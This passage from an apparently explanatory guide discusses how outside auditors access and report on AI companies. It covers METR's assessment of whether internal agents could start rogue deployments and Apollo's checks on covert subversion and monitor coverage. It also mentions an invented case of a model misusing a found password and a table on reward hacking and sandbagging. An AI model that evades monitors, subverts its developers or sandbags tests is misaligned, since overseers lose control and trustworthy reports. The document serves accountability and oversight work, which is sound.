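| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Something about risks across the company as well | A near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art |
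| AAL-3 | Evidence on the company's systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | Findings about the company that depend less on its word | Not yet feasible, so research and early pilots |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to test the company's honesty | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible, with pilots to follow those for AAL-3 |

A high level on one of the two scales doesn't imply a high level on the other. An evaluator with AL3 access could examine every part of a model and still not know that the company's staff use a more capable one internally. The AAL scale is meant to capture that kind of gap, since Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover internal deployment, information security and how the company makes decisions about safety. However, for an auditor looking for a dangerous ability in one particular model, the AL scale is a better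 guide to what to ask for.

Actual arrangements don't always fit a single access level either. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR could query the model and read its raw reasoning through an API, which is black-box access. But OpenAI also answered METR's questions about the model, which sounds like more than minimal information. Auditors tell readers more if they report the kind of model access, the information and the number of days separately instead of reporting only a level.

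Matching AL1 to AL3 with the EU Code is also only a proposal. Charnock and colleagues expect that what counts as best practice or the state of the art may change, so a company that promises "state of the art" access hasn't necessarily promised AL2.

### METR's pilot with four companies

For a pilot exercise in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether, between February 16 and March 16, AI agents working inside these companies could have started a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission.

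METR assessed the companies rather than any one product, and it plans to repeat the assessment periodically instead of waiting for new releases. An audit tied to releases would miss the risk from a model that a company uses internally for months before releasing it, or never releases at all.

The companies also gave METR a wide range of non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how quickly it was improving. The process included a questionnaire, which METR has since reused. In June, OpenAI supplied updated answers to its key claims for the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. An auditor who reuses a questionnaire can see which answers have changed and doesn't have to negotiate every item again.

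METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Means covers the harmful actions an agent could take, which METR could test itself on the models it had received. Opportunity depends on whether a company's safeguards would stop the agent. A test of the model can't show that, so METR had to rely more on what the companies told it. At Anthropic, it could also use the findings of an internal red-teaming exercise that an Anthropic employee had separately initiated.

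METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against security measures and monitoring. It expected the level of robustness that agents could plausibly achieve to increase substantially in the following months.

METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which of its non-public information could be made public. METR then wrote the joint report, which the companies had no right to approve. METR sent them a draft a week before the planned publication date, explicitly to notify them, and made minor edits in response to their comments.

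Until a company had approved its information for publication, it could leave the pilot without METR telling anyone. A company that disliked its private report could therefore withdraw, and readers can't know whether a fifth company did. METR tentatively plans a similar exercise for late 2026. Leaving unnoticed will be harder then, at least for the original four, because people will ask why if one of them is missing.

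METR also let the companies redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and noted this only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were left out without a note. METR itself omitted some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Readers can therefore learn a fair amount about the general risk from internal agents in early 2026, but much less about which of the four companies had the weakest safeguards.

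METR called the pilot an improvement on earlier evaluations, with more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence, but said it was not designed to provide robust accountability. The better terms did not immediately become standard. For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation in June, METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published text.

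### The promise of employee-like access

On September 12, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would follow Anthropic in expanding access for outside evaluators, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He promised "employee-like access" to internal systems.

"Employee-level access" can mean a lot of access or very little, since employees of a large company can't all see the same things. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is an example of a generous reading. In October, six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which cites TechCrunch. Anthropic also encouraged its employees to share information with them as they would with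 colleagues working on alignment risks. METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic gives other outside groups less information and narrower tasks.

METR published its own proposal for alignment assessments the same month, setting out a method for understanding the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's AI agents. In a passage quoted by Mother Jones, METR wrote that outside researchers running independent experiments should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". This includes the training code and the company's simulation tools. METR's wording is more useful than "employee-like" because it specifies which employees' access should be the benchmark.

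METR also wanted to analyse incidents inside companies, and used the Hugging Face attack as its example. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR's approach is to read transcripts, interview employees and study the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. In the password case, investigators would ask why the model had come to treat using a found password as acceptable, as well as count how often it used one.

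### Three dismissals

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had dealt with outside evaluators or worked closely on related issues. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation.

OpenAI and the researchers disagree about the reason for the firings. Korbak wrote that the company told him verbally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He said it didn't specify which messages it meant and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) printed in full. He believed he was really fired because he had spent months warning that the company was losing the ability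 to monitor its agents' reasoning.

Balesni said OpenAI told him in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. The three wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang warned that the dismissals would discourage remaining staff from raising concerns or working closely with outsiders.

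OpenAI denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns or speaking out. It said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, notes that the company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm. OpenAI didn't publish the details. It said it agreed with the researchers' recommendations, which included keeping its promise to evaluators.

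Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from these accounts who is right. The company may have evidence of a serious breach that it can't publish without making the breach worse, or it may equally have used a vague rule to get rid of three critics. Either way, employees who talk to auditors now have reason to be nervous, and if Korbak's account is accurate, they don't know what they could get into trouble for saying. An auditor can reduce this problem by getting the company to put in writing what staff may discuss and to promise not to punish anyone who stays within those limits.

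### The November agreements

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for a first phase of embedded assessments. It said assessors would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needed. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company's list of these resources includes checkpoints, source code, data, monitoring tools, documents and conversations with the staff who did the work.

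The individual agreements are narrower than that list. The table below draws mainly on OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements, which thezvi quotes at length, and on the Mother Jones report.

| Assessor | Task | Team or duration | Access | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and some researchers | Covers only agreed claims, models and periods |
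| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed | A first phase, with the scope of a second assessment still to be agreed | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Covers only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's post-training alignment evaluations | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Selected models, the evaluations and their results, safety documents and some researchers | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI only uses internally |
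| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models to monitor and debug training | Reports findings as the work progresses | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Works primarily for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. In two stages, it will examine four claims: that training didn't give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo will be able to query intermediate checkpoints and read reinforcement learning results, including the rewards and any available reasoning, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

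OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold information merely because it looks bad. This promise is valuable but will be hard for Apollo to enforce, because OpenAI decides whether a permitted reason applies and Apollo can't check the stated reason against a document it hasn't received.

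The rules about staff are unusually tight. OpenAI selects which employees Apollo can talk to about confidential matters, although Apollo can suggest names. If any other employee contacts Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Formal conversations go on the record, and Apollo works on OpenAI's machines, as Infobae reported. Employees on the approved list have the advantage of knowing that they are allowed to talk to Apollo. An employee who isn't on the list and knows about a dropped test would have to come forward with OpenAI's knowledge, a few weeks after the company dismissed three people in a dispute about outside communication.

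Von Arx complained that the assessors' scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Slack is a good test of what "employee-like" means, because it's where staff argue about problems before anyone writes a formal report. It's also full of personal remarks and commercial secrets, so a company could reasonably object to handing over all of it. But such messages can be valuable evidence, and the Claude review that revealed the dispute over Anthropic's risk rating in August had access to them.

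In its defence, OpenAI told NPR in a statement that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. The company also said the programme supports its commitments under the White House accord, the pledge it signed in September with five other companies. That may well be true, because the accord calls for independent assessments of safety controls, and OpenAI can satisfy that without giving anyone the access Altman promised.

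The agreements clearly fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce itself said its access was not comparable to an employee's. Korbak called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors and their planned work but made what is probably the most important criticism, that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. In terms of Brundage and colleagues' levels, the projects assess particular systems and claims much more than the company as a whole. Transluce's planned follow-on would get a little closer to assessing the company, since OpenAI intends to provide information on how evaluation results inform its release decisions.

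The audit is narrower than METR's October proposal, which envisions a broad survey of misalignment. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive". A search of one training run can't provide such a survey, and the published terms don't mention access to infrastructure on the scale METR wanted. But the run is OpenAI's largest of its kind, and it's a sensible place to look if its models are learning bad habits from rewards. Within the run, METR can set its own priorities and change its searches as it learns more, so it may find things that OpenAI didn't know to look for.

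Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, went further and argued that a truly independent investigation would not give the company the final say over so much of its scope. By that standard, very few AI audits so far would count as independent. METR's work on the Hugging Face attack, for which OpenAI set the dates, would not. METR still uncovered a good deal. A narrow scope is most harmful when people treat the findings as applying to the whole company.

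### Apollo and OpenAI disagree about the scope

In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said publicly that OpenAI was not providing the access it had promised. According to Infobae, citing TechCrunch, he wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment as covering only one part of one model's training. Outside experts told TechCrunch that this would prevent Apollo from credibly judging whether OpenAI's systems act on their developers' goals.

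Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access the company planned to give. He was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence its decisions while talks continued. He said evaluators had the company's largest training run so far, the transcripts, the monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Another member of OpenAI's technical staff argued that the "part" was the complete training run of a frontier model, according to Elbadil's *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (2026), an Arabic-language report.

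These descriptions don't necessarily contradict each other. Chen confirmed that the run in question was the reinforcement learning run on which OpenAI had used the most computing power. The run involves a very large amount of material, but it is only one stage in the training of one model.

The disagreement matters because Apollo has four claims to assess. Records from a single run could support a finding that the run did not reward subversion, but they can't establish that models never attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them, because that evidence is in the records of internal use. OpenAI had also assigned its largest reinforcement learning run to METR in November. If Apollo gets the same run and little else, two of the four assessors will be studying the same part of OpenAI's work, and Apollo will have no good way to assess some of its claims.

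Chen's reply allows a more favourable reading. Apollo's assessment has two stages, and the first concentrates on training, so OpenAI may have meant to start with this run and add more later. Neither side publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so it is hard to tell whether the company was withholding access or hadn't granted it yet. OpenAI also didn't say which part of Meinke's statement it considered inaccurate.

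A written list, agreed before the work began, could have prevented much of this argument. For each of the four claims, it would have stated which models, records and staff Apollo needed and the date by which OpenAI would provide them. The published terms use words like "selected" and "relevant", which each side can interpret in its own favour once the team has arrived.

Nightingale argued in a memo that Apollo had less access than OpenAI had announced, and too little for the checks it is supposed to make. Nightingale also predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. Apollo's terms do at least let it tell the public which questions it couldn't assess.

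## Agreeing what the auditor may publish

Apollo can name the questions it couldn't assess because its agreement with OpenAI covers publication as well as access. An auditor needs both. Suppose the auditor in the invented password case gets all the access it asked for and finds that the company never switched on the monitor for the coding agents its own staff use. The auditor reports this privately, and the company may well fix the problem, which is a benefit.

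But someone who reads the system card sees the same fall from 3% to 0.25% and the same line about monitoring as before the audit. The reader may even be a little worse off, because the company can now truthfully add that outside experts examined the model, and most people will assume that the experts would have spoken up about anything serious.

### Five powers over the text

A questionnaire in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) asked AI companies which publication arrangements had applied to their outside evaluators. The options included letting evaluators publish without the company's approval once the model was out, or after "company review/possible redaction". Companies could also answer that they had promised to reprint the evaluators' report in full in the model card, or that they had published the findings themselves.

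An agreement that allows "review" of the auditor's draft is vague, because "review" can cover at least five different powers. To see how they differ, suppose the draft contains this sentence: "In April, the monitor did not cover the company's internal coding agents, which accounted for 40% of the model's use."

Giving the company a right to correct facts usually helps the reader, because auditors who spend a few days in an unfamiliar company make mistakes. The company only needs to see the draft and send evidence, and the auditor can decide what to change. But the company's comments can extend to how the findings are presented. After OpenAI's feedback on the Hugging Face report, METR also edited emphasis and tone.

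If the company can remove confidential details, it might remove the 40% figure because it reveals how heavily staff rely on the model. Readers still learn that there was a gap, but they have to trust the auditor about its importance. How much the company can remove depends on how the contract defines "confidential". If the definition covers everything the auditor learns on the premises, the company can remove the whole sentence and most of the report.

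If the company's approval is required for the whole text, it can object without a reason. It can block the report, or withhold approval until the auditor writes that the monitor covered "most" of the model's use. Blocking alone can badly mislead readers, even if every published report is honest. Suppose a company commissions ten audits, three of them find something serious, and the company blocks those three. The public sees seven favourable reports and would reasonably conclude that auditors never find anything serious at this company.

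Delaying publication can be harmless or as bad as a veto. If the monitor still doesn't cover the coding agents, a few weeks' wait gives the company time to close the gap before anyone can exploit it. Delay doesn't make the report less reliable, but it does make it less useful. For example, if the company releases a new model every two months, a three-month delay means readers always learn about a model the company has already replaced. A delay with no end date is a refusal in practice. The survey's option of publishing without approval "after the model is released" could also delay publication indefinitely, since a company may never release a model it uses internally.

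The company's most damaging power is to forbid any mention that it removed something. An auditor who is free to mark the gaps can show readers which conclusions rest on evidence they can't see. Without that freedom, readers can't tell a complete report from one with omissions, so they have to be suspicious of both. Such a contract would also prevent the auditor from signing a redaction summary statement.

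METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's internal monitoring system in a pilot in July and August 2026. They gave the company a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the two groups could not independently disclose the redactions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The groups said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

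### What Anthropic and OpenAI asked for

In September 2026, both companies seemed to give up most of these powers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". It said companies and evaluators should agree on scope and access before testing, and disclose methods and conflicts of interest. It also said evaluators should control their findings while companies protect sensitive information.

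In October, however, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control in private talks over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the discussions said both companies wanted strict editorial control as recently as October 5. One person said the talks between Anthropic and some of the evaluators appeared to have moved on by October 8. Reuters did not report a similar shift at OpenAI.

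Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions. It said it had told evaluators it had worked with before that they control their methods, criteria and conclusions and decide what to publish. But it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while those evaluators learn how its models operate and build a working relationship with it.

OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of evaluators' reports. It said its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

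Reuters relied on unnamed sources, and a company's opening position in a negotiation may not end up in the contract. But neither company flatly denied the report. Anthropic objected to "significant" control as a description of all its talks, but confirmed that it wanted approval rights in some of them. OpenAI used the present tense to deny seeking one particular power. Both companies could have asked for strict control on October 5 and still answered accurately a few days later.

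Anthropic's exception for new evaluators is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement. A newcomer is more likely to misread a test or reveal something confidential by accident, which justifies letting Anthropic comment on the draft and remove secrets, but not approve the conclusions. New evaluators also have the least reputation to help them resist a change, and readers have no earlier work by which to judge them. The exception may matter soon, because in September Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator and said the two were still working out how Faculty would report its findings.

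OpenAI's account of its standard practice doesn't match the summer pilot, in which METR and Redwood couldn't disclose redactions on their own. The pilot ended before OpenAI's September statement, so the company may have changed its practice after the pilot. It's also unclear who decides which redactions are "major".

Reuters also saw a type of contract that AI companies already use with some evaluators, which can bar a firm from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies routinely ask this of the firms they work with. It matters more for an auditor, whose job is to produce information about the company, because the definition of "confidential" determines how much of that information the public gets.

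No outside rule sets what an auditor may publish. The White House accord calls for independent evaluations but doesn't specify how to carry them out. Evaluators published their own minimum conditions in a letter: independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that without standards, companies control the access evaluators depend on, which gives the companies leverage over what evaluators report.

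### Apollo's terms, clause by clause

The best public example of a negotiated compromise is Apollo Research's November agreement with OpenAI. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses the term "meta-transparency" for Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, and describes this right as an essential part of the pilot. thezvi quotes Apollo's summary of the disclosure terms.

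Apollo will publish two reports, one on the claim about training incentives and one on the other three claims it is assessing. Each will set out methods, conclusions and limitations. Because Apollo has announced both reports, people will notice if either doesn't appear.

OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". The word "simply" still lets OpenAI request redactions to an unfavourable finding on other grounds, and an embarrassing finding nearly always contains some confidential detail. One way to test a disputed redaction is to ask whether OpenAI would have removed the same detail from a favourable finding. If a company would publish that its monitor covers 99% of internal use, it can't plausibly call the figure a trade secret when it is 60%.

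Apollo's summary also leaves unclear what happens if OpenAI requests a redaction and Apollo refuses. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) describes OpenAI as able to redact the final report, a stronger power than the right to request redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a protocol for resolving disputes, so the companies at least anticipated the problem.

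Apollo can then explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Apollo may be sure of a conclusion because it saw the evidence, while a reader who sees only the conclusion has nothing to check. Apollo can tell readers that it is confident but that they can't verify the conclusion, which is more honest than leaving them to guess. METR and Redwood did not have the right to explain this in the summer pilot.

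Under the last term, Apollo can't publish information based on discussions with OpenAI employees unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI provides an attestation, which is a formal statement by the company that a fact is true. If OpenAI declines to give one, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI told NPR that it has a process for assessors to get statements about things they have learned informally, Boise State Public Radio reported.

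This rule makes sense because an auditor who publishes a remark from a meeting as fact may be wrong. Employees misremember, speculate, or know only their own part of the company. An attestation also protects the employee a little, because the public statement comes from the company. But the rule lets OpenAI control the information that is hardest to get from documents.

### One finding in three versions

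In an invented case under the same terms, the auditor is assessing the company's claim that its models never attempted subversion during internal use. The company's main evidence is that the monitor raised no alarms. An approved engineer tells the auditor that the monitor was off for internal coding agents for nine weeks, from March 2 to May 3.

In the first version, the company attests to the engineer's account. The public reads:

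> The company attests that its monitor did not cover internal coding agents from March 2 to May 3. We did not confirm the dates. The lack of alarms in those weeks is not evidence that the agents behaved well.

Readers can be fairly confident that the gap existed, since companies seldom invent embarrassing facts about themselves, but less confident that it lasted only nine weeks. The company might instead offer to attest that "monitoring covered the large majority of internal use in the first half of the year", which could be true but would hide the gap. To prevent this, the auditor should write the sentence and ask the company to confirm, correct or decline it.

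In the second version, the company refuses. The auditor can't mention the engineer's account, so the public reads:

> We asked the company to state formally which internal agents its monitor covered, but it declined. We therefore cannot rule out that models attempted subversion during internal use.

This is vague, but it's more informative than an ordinary redaction. If the engineer had been wrong, the company could have attested that the monitor did cover the agents. The refusal therefore suggests that the answer is either embarrassing or secret, although the company may also be unsure of the facts. A company could weaken this inference by adopting a policy of refusing every request, just as frequent redactions make each one less informative.

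In the third version, the auditor compares the monitor's log with the records of what the agents did, and can publish without an attestation:

> From March 2 to May 3, internal coding agents completed 2,310 runs. The monitor's log contains no entry for any of them, although it covers every run in the weeks before and after.

The company could still ask the auditor to remove the number of runs as confidential. The auditor would then write that it had removed a figure at the company's request and that the conclusion didn't depend on that figure. This third version gives readers the strongest evidence, because it doesn't rely on the engineer's memory or the company's goodwill. The auditor still learned where to look from the conversation. But this version requires access to both sets of records, so it isn't available if the agreed scope covers only a training run.

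Without the right to report a refusal, the auditor in the second version could have written only that the monitor raised no alarms, which is true but omits the refusal.

According to thezvi, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed argue that the structure of the assessments makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants. They are partly right, because OpenAI can probably keep a particular incident out of Apollo's report by refusing an attestation and withholding the records. But it would be much harder for OpenAI to keep readers from learning that Apollo had asked for something and not received it.

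### What the other assessors may publish

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can set different terms for each assessor. The publication terms do differ between assessors, and Apollo's aren't the best on every point.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce has editorial control over its report. OpenAI gets an advance copy and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It will also report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected the results.

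The serious restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will have access to at least one. If the tests for deception work well on released models but fail on the internal one, the public report could include only the good results. Readers might then think better of OpenAI's testing than Transluce does.

Transluce has some protection against this. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete, unredacted findings. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee, either directly or after raising them with OpenAI's executives. So a bad result about an internal model would at least reach people who oversee the company, although the public would have to trust them to act on it.

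ITPro reported that Goodfire will also publish its findings. Because Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, its publications are better read as collaborative research than as an audit. OpenAI's general promise that assessors can publish their findings applies to METR. OpenAI's protocols also provide for "responsible disclosure periods". In computer security, this term means a delay during which the company can fix a weakness before others hear of it.

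### Leaks, rivals and trade secrets

The companies have a lot to lose. Reuters reports that both are seeking trillion-dollar valuations before possible stock market listings, and that they worry evaluators who work inside one company could take proprietary information to a rival. Publication also carries a security risk. The sentence about the unmonitored coding agents would be very useful to someone planning to misuse them, at least until the company fixed the gap.

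The strongest argument for letting companies redact is that they would otherwise withhold sensitive material from auditors. Apollo Research has called for outsiders to examine whole training runs, including the practice environments, reward signals and datasets, all of which would be valuable to a competitor. A company that had to let the auditor publish everything it found would probably refuse access, and the public would then get neither the details nor the auditor's conclusions.

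In October, the measures under discussion included having company employees observe the embedded teams at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. In the summer pilot, researchers from METR and Redwood already had company escorts and used devices that never left the premises. OpenAI's November protocols add conflict-of-interest disclosures and "cool off periods".

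These measures address the fear of rivals better than control over the text does. An evaluator who wants to pass a secret to a competitor can do so in conversation, however carefully OpenAI or Anthropic has edited the report. Redaction can keep secrets out of the published report. The company does not need to approve the auditor's conclusions to prevent either kind of leak, and a note that the company removed a detail can be general enough not to reveal the secret.

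The measures also have drawbacks. An employee will speak less freely with a colleague watching. Observers may learn which tests the auditor plans to run, and evaluators have their own secrets to protect. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) discusses both the evaluator's privacy and the developer's. A ban on working for more than one developer at once is reasonable for individuals, but if it covered whole organisations, METR would have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, and few groups could replace it.

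Some disputes will remain under any arrangement. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. For example, Anthropic's estimate of the extra computing power behind Opus 4 was both commercially sensitive and material to METR's assessment.

### Clauses to ask for

An auditor can turn these failures into contract terms. The wording and time limits below are suggestions, which a lawyer would need to tighten.

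| Model clause | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|
| The company may point out factual errors within ten working days. The auditor decides what to change and publishes a summary of any other changes it makes in response. | METR edited emphasis and tone after OpenAI's comments, and readers can't see what changed. |
| The company may remove only details in the categories listed in this contract, and only if it would also remove them from a favourable finding. | Some existing contracts bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without consent. |
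| The auditor doesn't need the company's approval for its conclusions or its text, including in a first engagement. | Anthropic reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. |
| The auditor may publish 30 days after sending the draft. The company may extend this once, by up to 60 days, to fix a specific security weakness. | A delay without an end date works as a veto. |
| The auditor may always state that the company removed something, where, and how this affects the conclusions and readers' ability to check them. | METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose redactions in the summer pilot. |
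| The company confirms, corrects or declines each proposed attestation within ten working days. The auditor may publish the subject of any request that the company declines. | In the invented case, a narrower attestation could have hidden the nine-week gap, and a refusal could have left readers unsure what the auditor had asked. |
| The auditor may publish findings about internal models without identifying the model. | Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. |
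| The auditor may publish a list of the access it requested and the company's answers. | Apollo and OpenAI argued in public about access without identifying a refused request. |
| If either side ends the work early, the auditor may say that it took place and ended. The company may not end it because of an unfavourable finding. | Companies could leave METR's early 2026 pilot without anyone knowing. |

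Few companies will accept the whole list. An auditor that has to compromise can let the company withhold many confidential details, and even accept a longer fixed delay, as long as it keeps the right to tell readers what the company removed or refused. If a company won't agree to that, the auditor should consider turning down the work, or at least insist that the company not cite the audit in public.

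## Checking the evaluation results

Once the terms are agreed, an auditor can start checking the test results, such as the 12 bad runs out of 400 in the password case. To check this figure, the auditor can review the test's design, rescore the 400 transcripts, rerun the test, or build a different one. Each method relies less on the company's own work than the one before it, but tends to take longer.

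Much of the published advice on these methods comes from the industry being examined, including *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of companies that build the most capable models. *Third-Party Assessments* distinguishes between confirming a developer's tests and challenging them with different ones. Confirmation includes methodology review, replication and "holistic review", in which the reviewer follows the argument from the test results to a conclusion about safety. METR (2026) did roughly this kind of review for the Opus 4.6 sabotage report. The Forum has no name for re-scoring transcripts, but it is clearly a form of confirmation.

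The other source, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), covers how to set up a test so that its result supports a particular claim.

Most of this is advice a careful scientist would give anyway. The industry's point of view shows more in what the two documents leave out. Neither explains how an auditor could check that a company had handed over every run. The Forum wants assessors to receive "only the minimum information necessary", which is hard to define before anyone knows what went wrong. OpenAI's guidance covers claims about what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and how it compares with other models. A footnote leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment or other tendencies, and the password test is a test of that kind.

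### Reviewing the method

Following the Forum's list, a reviewer reads the design of the password test and checks three things. The first is whether the test measures what the company claims. It might not if the ban on touching the machine was in a file the model never opened. The second is whether the test covers enough situations, or whether the model only ever finds a password in a log file. The third is whether the scoring rules and statistics support the 3% figure.

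To review a test's design, the reviewer needs the test specification, the reasoning behind it, the scoring rules and the statistical method, but not access to the model. The Forum considers such reviews most valuable early, when the developer can still change the test.

A review of the method can't catch mistakes that only show up when the test runs. Suppose the design puts the password in a log file on every simulated network, but a bug left it out of half of them. The reviewer would find the design sound, but the model had the chance to misuse a password in only 200 runs, and its misuse rate among those runs was 6%.

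The best-known case of method review concerns gpt-oss, the open-weight models OpenAI released in 2025. Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, so OpenAI tested whether a malicious actor could retrain gpt-oss to reach "High" capability in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. "High" is a threshold in OpenAI's own safety rules. To run the test, OpenAI's staff retrained the models themselves, a technique called adversarial fine-tuning.

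According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company asked outside assessors to review this work because few organisations outside the major AI developers have the equipment and skills to repeat it. Over several weeks, the assessors received transcripts from the tests and details of the retraining method. They recommended improvements to the retraining and the tests of worst-case risk, and pointed out gaps that mattered for the decision. OpenAI says it addressed those gaps and changed the final retraining process in response to the feedback.

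OpenAI doesn't itemise the recommendations in that account. It used the gpt-oss research paper and system card to record which ones it had adopted, and gave its reasons for declining the rest. METR, one of the reviewers, published its own summary of its recommendations and OpenAI's response in October 2025. Readers can compare the two versions, but METR's summary probably isn't entirely independent, because OpenAI said at the time that it reviewed and approved assessors' publications.

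Other companies should also record which recommendations they decline. Declined recommendations show what the reviewers still considered weak, whereas a list of adopted ones mostly makes the company look responsive. In the password case, the reviewer might ask for 100 more runs with the ban in the opening instruction, and the company might refuse because the release is a week away. A reader who knows this will take the 3% figure less seriously.

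The gpt-oss reviewers still had to judge OpenAI's retraining without being able to retrain the model themselves. If OpenAI's engineers had chosen a poor training setting, the retrained model would have looked less dangerous than a determined attacker could make it. The reviewers might have noticed this in the transcripts, but they couldn't test a better setting. Outsiders can do that once an open-weight model is public, but by then the developer can't withdraw it.

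### Scoring the transcripts again

To check the company's scoring, the auditor gets a list of all the runs, including crashed ones, along with the transcripts and the scoring code. The auditor reads the 12 runs that the company counted as misuse and a random sample of the other 388, and scores each transcript without looking at the company's score. Then the auditor compares the two sets of scores and reads more transcripts if they differ.

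In the transcripts, the auditor should also look for behaviour that makes a score misleading. OpenAI's guidance lists five such hazards.

| Hazard | Usual effect on a test of ability | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking: the model exploits a shortcut in the task or the scoring | Score too high | Successes without the intended work |
| Refusal | Score too low | Runs in which the model declined the task |
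| Contamination: the model met the task or its answer in training or online | Score too high | Details of the task that the model knows before solving it |
| Broken tasks | Often too low | Missing files, unreliable tools, or correct answers that the software rejected |
| Sandbagging: the model underperforms on purpose | Score too low | Reasoning about being in a test and what a high score might lead to |

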